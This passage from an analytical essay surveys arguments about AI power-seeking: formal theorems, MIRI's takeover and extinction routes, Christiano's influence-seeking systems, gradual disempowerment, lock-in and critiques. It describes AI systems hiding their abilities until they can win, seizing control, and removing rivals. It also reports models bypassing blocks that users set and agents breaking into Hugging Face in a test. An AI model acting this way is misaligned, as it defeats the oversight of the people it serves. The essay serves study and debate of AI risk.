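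This ranking depends on how the rewards are distributed. If shutdown were the only state with any reward, it would have the most power. To avoid having to choose a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its relabellings, the functions produced by shuffling the same rewards among the states. They count the relabellings for which going right is optimal and going left is not, then count those for which the opposite is true. When they write that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that the first count is at least as large as the second whichever reward function one starts with, and strictly larger for at least some of them.

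For example, suppose one state has a reward of 0 and the other seven have a reward of 1. There are eight relabellings, one for each state that could have the 0.

| State with reward 0 | Better room | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Left entrance | Right | The agent cannot enter the left room without passing through it |
| Left lower spot | Right | In the left room, the agent cannot avoid it for long |
| Right entrance | Left | The agent cannot enter the right room without passing through it |
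| Left upper spot | Neither | The agent can stay at the lower spot |
| Right upper or lower spot (two cases) | Neither | The agent can stay at the other spot |
| Corridor or shutdown (two cases) | Neither | The rewards inside the rooms are the same |

Two relabellings favour right, one favours the alternative, and five favour neither. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, three relabellings favour each side and two favour neither. So "most" can mean a very small majority of the relabellings that favour either side, or no majority at all. The count also gives every relabelling the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

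The proof starts from the fact that every route through the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers routes that the left room lacks. If going left is better under some reward function, then swapping the rewards of the two rooms, place by place, gives a function under which going right is better. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left. The same reasoning applies when counting the relabellings under which each state has more power.

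Exact copies of this kind are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove results for a maximally patient agent, which maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Only the places where this agent can end up matter. Shutdown is one of them, and if the agent could stay for ever in at least two others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most" as before. In the eight-state example with independent random rewards, shutdown is the best choice a little under a quarter of the time.

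A larger environment offers more alternatives to shutdown. Turner and colleagues discuss the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but relabel the rewards, and show that most reward functions favour staying alive, even though very few resemble the real scoring system. If a thousand equally accessible final states had independent random rewards, shutdown would be the best of them only one time in a thousand. This strongly supports the claim that agents would favour survival, provided that their goals are as varied as the relabellings.

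The case for taking resources from people is weaker. Keeping options open can be a reason to leave things alone. Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it rules out anything that requires an intact vase. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because they measure power as an average over goals, so a state can count as powerful if it serves a few goals extremely well, even if most goals would be better served elsewhere. They only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

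The theorem also concerns perfect decision-making in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency extends beyond perfect decision-making to a wide range of *retargetable* procedures, meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the goal, redirects them towards different outcomes. Any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. This makes the result relevant to imperfect systems, but it is still a count of possible goals. Thorstad objects that such a count is little evidence about the goals of any actual agent.

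### Random agents and decision trees

Both theorems apply to fairly particular kinds of problem. The original one, for example, assumes that an agent wants to maximise a sum of rewards collected over time. To get a more general version, the philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaced the Markov decision process with a *decision tree*, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, so it gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

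A *random agent* in his sense maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about what it values. Its utility function may come from any probability distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the utilities of different outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, every range of possible values has a probability above zero, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. It chooses at random between equally good options.

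Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Offered a choice between more and less power, a random agent may be at least as likely to take more as to take less (weak convergence), more likely to take more (strict), or take more with probability 1 (absolute). The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. The table shows his results for four ways of comparing power.

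| Way of comparing power | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the other position offers, and every small variation on each | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

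To illustrate the result for inclusion, suppose that 10% of random agents would rate one of the extra lotteries above everything in the smaller set. They all choose the more powerful position. The other 90% can get what they want from either position and toss a coin, so 55% of all agents choose the more powerful one. Interiority makes that choice certain because any agent with preferences can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every such agent would run at least a small risk to be in the more powerful position.

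These results support much of Omohundro and Bostrom's list. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left to it is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so it loses no options by surviving. Free information also removes no options, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney counts better reasoning as a way of getting information when it extracts more from existing evidence. He considers the case for acquiring money, energy and computing power weaker, because it requires them to help with every possible goal.

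The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if we define power as an ability to get what we want that has no downsides, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others. A company that builds a factory, for instance, can no longer spend the same money on a laboratory.

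Permuted inclusion allows for such differences because it requires only that one position offer as wide a choice as the other. Tarsney shows why this is not enough for a strict tendency. Suppose going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. One has a 1/3 chance of A and 1/2 of B, and the other has a 1/6 chance of A and 2/3 of B, with C still at 1/6 in both. Down is the more powerful option, because swapping A and B turns the lottery for going up into one of the two for going down. But agents that prefer A go up and agents that prefer B go down, and the two preferences are equally likely, so the extra choice benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

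If permuted interiority holds, the tendency to choose the more powerful position is strict again, because that position then has extra lotteries in every direction. Some agents will still choose the less powerful position if it offers exactly the outcomes they want. Tarsney's proposition therefore shows only that these agents are a minority, and it doesn't give the size of the majority.

He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent is more likely to do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with nine good outcomes and one bad one, prefers the first position because it can rule out the bad outcome,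 which would still have a 1/12 chance in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and nine bad ones, prefers the second position because it can raise the chance of the good outcome to 25%, compared with 11% in the first. Which position a random agent is likely to choose therefore depends on whether easily pleased agents are more common, and Tarsney's three conditions don't settle that.

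The difficulty matters less for an agent that could obtain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the last example would want it. No agent is likely to obtain it completely, but Tarsney shows that expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it can expect without seeking it. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.2 by cooperating with people, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 20%, but if it can expect 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts much more about superhuman agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like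 ours. Today even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

Even a weak tendency to seek power could be alarming. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he uses a random agent to represent our ignorance, and does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts arguments, such as Omohundro's, that optimisation forces them to. An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about an agent, this aversion would be no more likely than an attraction to power, so the overall tendency might remain. But developers are not so ignorant about their agents, because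 they can try to train them to have the aversion.

### From control to human loss

An agent can gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they instead wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if nobody else could prevent it. An indifferent superintelligence would therefore come into conflict with people if its plans required something they also needed, or if they were able and willing to stop it.

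Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to take both resources and control. They compare it with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which captures pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because this helps it win, without hating anyone. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who block the path count as obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle". So do people who try to switch the system off or change its goal.

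The institute describes three ways this could lead to human extinction, one of which it calls "resource extraction". People need air, sunlight, water and food, and a system could use the matter and energy in these, and in human bodies, for something else. The institute argues that being useful would protect people only temporarily, because a superintelligence could replace their work with something more efficient, as people replaced horses with cars. This argument explains why taking what people need would help the system, but how strong a reason the system has to take the last of those resources depends on how much it would gain from them.

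Under the "competition for control" argument, people are a possible threat to a superintelligence, if only because they could build a second one with different goals. The institute thinks a system that could easily and permanently remove all its rivals probably would. This is a good reason to take away people's ability to build a rival. It is a weaker reason to kill them, since destroying the chip factories and guarding the remaining computers might be enough. The reason to kill them is stronger if killing everybody is easier or more reliable than watching them.

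The third possibility, "infrastructure proliferation", would apply even to a system so powerful that people were no threat to it. If the system built one factory that could build others, and the number doubled every week, there would be about a million after twenty weeks. The institute argues that large-scale industry of this kind could release enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, and that the system would "wipe humans out as a side-effect". It would not have to want anything people have. But the argument assumes that machines can reproduce very quickly from local materials, and that the system would build on the Earth at that speed instead of slowing down or moving elsewhere.

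The institute adds that not knowing a system's goal is no reason to think a good outcome is as likely as a bad one, just as winning a lottery isn't as likely as losing it merely because those are the two possible outcomes. It argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people. Like the theorems, this argument relies on counting possible goals. It supports a forecast only if the way real systems are developed is about as likely to miss the good goals as a random draw would be. The institute's case for that depends on its separate claim that developers cannot reliably give systems the goals they intend.

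All three routes also depend on premise 5, that the system would succeed. As a minimum for the system's abilities, the institute asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. The institute accepts that experiments and construction would not speed up as much. It expects the system to compensate with careful planning and simulation, and to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which it could test and multiply quickly. It also expects the system to hide its abilities until it could win, and to attempt several takeovers at once, only one of which would have to work.

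These assumptions are much stronger than the assumption that the system is cleverer than people. The system has to turn its ideas into physical power despite any defences that people and other AI systems organise. It also needs human workers until it can run power stations, mines and factories without them.

In an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement, critics objected that it assumes a very rapid rise in ability. If systems about as good as people at programming and research existed for several years before any superintelligence, people could use them to prepare. One critic judged that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky replied by comparing the system to a dragon that a city is raising. However slowly the dragon grows, what the city learned while it was young and harmless must still hold on the day it can burn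 the city down. The critic agreed that such a day would come but denied that this alone makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

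## The case that institutions could stop serving people without any takeover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's three routes to extinction all depend on premise 5, that a superintelligence would win a contest with humanity. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a failure without such a contest, in which people gradually lose control of their future because many ordinary systems become very good at meeting measurable targets.

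A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error helps much less if the aim is for Bob to work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure success at that within a few weeks. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people achieve easily measured goals and how well they achieve other goals. He expected governments to get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and investment firms to get better at increasing people's wealth on paper than their control over resources.

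Goodhart's law would then apply across a whole society. A police force that has to reduce complaints may start by solving more crimes and later find that hiding its failures and suppressing complaints works better. Companies that aim at profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

For a while, people notice such failures and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, that job also becomes too hard for people to do alone, so they hand it to more AI systems, which developers again train on something measurable. Christiano doubted that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

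Something similar already happens on a small scale. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing software that learns from biased arrest records. The communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. But critics noticed this fault, and Christiano's prediction depends on faults that people fail to notice or can't agree to fix. He was also describing what happens if researchers fail at *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

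### Why institutions have served people so far

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system followed its instructions. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed human work and thought to function, so any that neglected basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI systems can do the work and the thinking, that protection disappears, and people's deliberate influence weakens too.

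*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Using AI systems to make decisions is not disempowerment in itself, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take back authority. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why people would lose that power as well.

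### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, a customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all benefit from supplying it. The customer has money to spend mainly because they can do useful work too.

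Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people, including whatever new work appears. A firm that insisted on careful human oversight would then lose business to faster competitors. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would make them easier to replace. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a related loss in software development, where companies save money by cutting junior jobs but later run short of experts who can check and maintain the AI's output.

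Wages could be a poor warning sign of this. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while they control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, suppose people control 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year. AI systems direct the other 1% to purposes that no person chose, and it grows by 15% a year. After about fifty years the two amounts are equal, although people are eleven times as rich as at the start. This example assumes that some wealth escapes human control and its returns never come back to people, which is the step that critics dispute most. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them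 for land and energy.

### The state and the comparison with oil

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a key reason states became more responsive to their people. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

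If taxes on AI companies paid for the government, and AI systems did the policing and administration, the government would have much less to lose by ignoring citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. Automated surveillance could also stop a protest before it became large enough to matter.

The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, whose government lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to a government that depends on taxing AI, and argues for passing such taxes early, while governments still have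 a reason to care about citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. These two countries better illustrate how people can live in reasonable comfort with little say in how their country is run.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. Many countries would also have strong democratic institutions when AI arrived. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and it buys food and medicine from places where people do the work. A government with an automated army wouldn't need the soldiers, and if AI replaced workers everywhere, it wouldn't need the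 officials or the foreign workers either. The oil states are some evidence that governments respond more to people they depend on, but they can't show what would happen if governments stopped depending on anyone.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and art as things that compete to spread from person to person. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. The damage from these has been limited because communities with ruinous ideologies tended to lose out to others, and the ideologies disappeared with them.

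That limit holds only while ideas need human attention and believers. Once AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas themselves, an ideology could flourish while its human followers did badly, or with no human followers at all. AI systems would also supply companionship and advice that people now get from one another, so people would see more and more of their culture through AI.

An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney did little harm. It also spread at first because people found it fascinating, so it is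 not yet a case of culture without a human audience.

### Why a loss in one place weakens correction in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between these systems through the same connections that might let them correct each other, as when a government regulates companies or public opinion restrains the government. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to influence voters and officials, and a growing ability to do so.

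Even a well-meant correction may only move the problem from one institution to another. If people lose their wages and the government gives them an income funded by taxes on AI companies, they come to depend on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. If the government also regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read and hear.

This shows that redistribution would not be enough by itself, but it could still help. Pensioners already live on savings and state payments, and they have considerable political influence in many democracies. Legal rights can evidently protect people who no longer work. Nobody has tested whether they would protect a whole population if there were no working majority whose cooperation the government needed.

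### Institutions under a single superintelligence

In the gradual version, the institutions themselves produce the loss, so better rules for companies, taxes or elections might prevent it. A single superintelligence with the wrong goals would instead use or oppose each institution according to how it affected those goals. It could use company law to hold property and hire people through a human director. It might let elections continue, since cancelling them would alarm people and it would lose little by allowing them if it could predict or sway the results. A court that could order its shutdown would be an obstacle. Legal reform would restrain such a system only while people could enforce the law against it.

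Christiano connected the two versions in the second half of *What failure looks like*. He argued that training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have a good reason to perform well in training. They would make themselves useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. There might also be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders might find one day that their automated forces ignored an order. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, but found it very plausible that it would by default.

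A commenter on the post warned that readers had concluded that nobody seizes power by force in these scenarios. The scenarios could still end in a takeover, even if they begin without one. If AI systems come to control most of the world's military strength, people could not take back their institutions even if they all agreed to.

Writers often compare people in such a future to colonised peoples. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America have better tools and wider connections than ever, and produce remarkable art, yet are marginal within the states around them. India's history is a harsher comparison. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company, a British trading company, the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company came to rule much of India, while the emperors kept their title for almost another century.

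These cases show that a stronger party can govern through existing institutions and leave their names unchanged. They are much weaker evidence about what AI systems would do. Colonisers had human needs and ambitions, and the peoples they conquered had no part in designing them, whereas developers have at least some influence over an AI system's goals. Disease also killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, so the conquests there don't show what better planning can achieve by itself. In another respect, the comparison may be too hopeful, because colonial governments often needed local labour and independence movements could therefore use strikes and non-cooperation against them. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not have that weakness.

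### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is a state in which some set of values or institutions can no longer be changed. Weaker forms are common. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped establish a single standard. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička uses this example to show how one political event can settle a choice for a very long time. Changing the gauge now would be hugely expensive, but nobody would go to war to prevent it.

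If an agent that protects its goals relies on courts, tax offices and armies to achieve a goal, reforming them could defeat that goal just as changing the agent's code could. The agent would therefore want to keep those institutions from changing too, though it could let people change anything that didn't affect the goal, such as the rules of football.

Rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever have failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, officials reinterpreted their laws or rivals defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people in every area could remove these obstacles and make it technically possible for institutions to pursue fixed values for millions of years or more. Software doesn't die of old age. Copies of one system could hold every official post, and if a new case made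 it unclear what the founders wanted, officials could consult an exact copy of a mind that shared the founders' values.

Copying also protects against accidental change. Suppose the institution keeps fifteen copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and once a year restores any copy that differs from the majority. The goals can change only if at least eight copies become corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

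This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not account for a flaw that all of them share. The institution would also have to prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, a writer whose own case for the importance of this century relies on lock-in calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledges that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. The later work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman addresses whether lock-in is possible. Its likelihood depends on whether anyone gains enough control to impose it, and the same methods could also protect institutions that serve people well.

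### Would owners and voters still be in charge?

The fullest critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that many people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If human wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't force them to give their property away, because an owner can leave an investment entirely to AI systems and still keep the profit. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could quickly make more systems, which might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also still decide which films, books and ideas found a market.

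The critique also argues that, because a few countries and companies lead in AI, every human would lose power only if perhaps a few dozen people at the top competed so fiercely that they all lost control, even though truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. If researchers have solved alignment, its guess is that every human losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

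This is a good reason to think that some people might keep power. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, because if a few dozen people decide the future, nearly all of humanity has lost the ability to steer it. The critique agrees that economic and political pressures could concentrate power in this way without anyone planning it. Ownership also may not give control. Shareholders today rely on auditors, courts and rival managers to keep a company honest. If AI systems did all of these jobs and shared the same faults, the owners might resemble Christiano's investors, whose advisers only make them think their money has had an effect.

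The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned of a "Turing trap", in which workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines replace them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that this phrase obscures the possibility of democratic control over the technology. People who lose their jobs keep their votes, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments have respected votes partly because they needed the voters for other things. The disagreement is about how much that need has mattered, and the evidence from the oil states doesn't settle it.

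### Could AI advisers prevent the loss?

If everyone had an honest AI adviser on their side, they might see the danger early and know what to demand. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that not handing over decisions to well-aligned systems could be a grave mistake, because these systems might be wiser and less selfish than people and could increase our effective control over events.

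That depends on whom the systems serve. LaCroix argues that we have to ask for whom a system is aligned, because a system can work almost perfectly, and openly, while favouring one group's goals over another's. For example, a bank's adviser might do exactly what the bank wants.

People might also choose bad AI advisers. The critique gives its own best case for gradual disempowerment, in which about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The minority who insist on the truth use AI less, partly on moral grounds, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. People whose success depends on faulty systems adopt beliefs that justify using them. All this could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system seeking it.

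According to the critique, such a situation would probably not last. If AI systems were only slightly misaligned, people could set millions of them to work on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed, and the systems would probably solve it unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work. This reply is strong if people recognise the fault and want it fixed, but weaker if the fault is flattery that customers are paying for.

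### Societies have resisted and adapted before

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Past technological change led to organised resistance, such as Luddite machine-breaking in England in 1811 and 1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

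*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow danger gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest warning signs to monitor, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the share of GDP that goes to AI.

These points count heavily against any claim that the loss is inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising is much harder to suppress when soldiers might refuse to fire. If AI removes the need for workers and soldiers, people will have to secure their protections before it does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete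 with AI systems acting alone, so some workers may keep their bargaining power for a while. But they may also see the least reason to use it then, because wages are still rising during that period in Kulveit and colleagues' model.

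## The case that the argument stops short of catastrophe

In both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's routes to extinction and Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, a system seeks power because power is useful to it, and people end up with none. The philosopher Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but argues that defenders of this view have not shown that a system would take so much power, and harm people so badly, that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

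### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together.

1. *Goal realisation*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

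Bostrom states the first claim in his definition of a convergent goal and infers the second from it. The inference is doubtful because agents usually care about several things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is stronger still because it concerns how much power an agent would seek. Nearly everyone seeks some money, far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world. Most of us would fail if we tried, but most of us also find the idea unappealing.

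Gallow makes a similar point about costs in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence would have to give up very little to do such things. He replies that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because a system that could earn a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up only an afternoon's work on its goal, whether that was calculating digits of pi or something else, while a person might give up a career.

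Even the first claim needs more explanation than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. If an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, we have to specify which alternative we are comparing the action with. Buying a second computer makes a machine more likely to reach the trillionth digit of pi than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than spending the same hour calculating.

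Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the point about degree to countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, because it may also care at least modestly about their people. Similarly, an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction.

These comparisons have limits. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing banks, and the police might stop him if his scruples didn't. The paperclip maker has no scruples, and if premise 5 is true, no one could stop it, so the bank example doesn't make it any less dangerous. The example does show that we can't tell from the usefulness of power whether a real system would be more like the paperclip maker or more like Thorstad. It also matters how many ruthless agents it would take to cause a disaster. A society can survive a few bank robbers because everyone else can stop them, but a single ruthless superintelligence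 might be enough to cause a disaster.

### How badly misaligned would a system have to be?

Defenders often argue for the third claim by saying that people will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that this argument uses "misaligned" in two senses. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers built systems with faults that small. But such a small fault gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

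He suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Suppose a system counts each paperclip as worth 1, and that giving people proper weight would mean counting their disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000. A system that underweights people might count it as a loss of only 10, so a takeover that produced eleven extra paperclips would be worthwhile. A system prone to swamping might count the full million and still take over, because its factories could make a billion paperclips. But if the total value of paperclips levelled off at 1,000, the second system's gain from a takeover could never outweigh the loss.

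Swamping is the harder of the two problems for designers, because a system can give people exactly the right weight and still sacrifice them. It also makes the green tea example less harmless than it looks. If the system valued each cup slightly too highly, and that value never declined as cups were added, it might arrange trillions of cups at the expense of nearly everything else. It would have to keep people alive to drink the tea, but it would not have to let them choose how to spend their time.

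Defenders of the argument give three reasons to expect serious faults in a system's goals. Designers reward a proxy for what they want, a goal that worked well in training may work badly elsewhere, and people may not notice either problem, partly because a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Thorstad agrees that all of this happens to some extent. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he argues that no known case is nearly as severe as the misalignment the argument depends on, and that many involve very simple systems.

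That is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the key collector as evidence of a coming catastrophe. It is less reassuring about swamping, because an agent in a small maze cannot sacrifice humanity for keys, however highly it values them. The same weighting could be disastrous in a more powerful system.

### Would a system that understands language make such mistakes?

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that badly specified objectives are becoming a less important source of misalignment. A *language agent* uses a language model to plan how to meet an objective that a person states in ordinary words, then carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Designers of older systems had to turn what they wanted into a formula, which always left something out. Language models have a good grasp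 of morality and of what people mean, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

Thorstad tested this on Russell's example of the machine that gives everybody tumours. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. It refused just as firmly to collect keys while ignoring chests.

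The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without acting on it. A successful swindler, for example, has to know what honest people expect. GPT-4o's answers show that it has the relevant knowledge, but they describe an imaginary situation in which it lost nothing by refusing. They are weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could finish a hard task only by a forbidden method.

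Events in 2026 gave this reply some support. In *AI #178*, the blogger thezvi wrote that models at OpenAI completed tasks using methods they knew the user did not intend and had tried to block. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, a minority refused to take part because they considered it "unethical". So these systems could understand the moral objection, but it stopped only some of them.

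Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, suggests that a system may not need to share human values to be safe. An AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, just as an accountant might handle a charity's money honestly without caring about the charity. If that is right, defenders of the argument have to show not only that a system's deeper motives are strange, but also that they would override its instructions when the stakes were highest.

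Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore a strong answer to the fear that a machine would take a careless request literally because it didn't understand what the person meant. It tells us much less about which of the things a system understands will guide its choices.

### Three objections to the theorem on keeping options open

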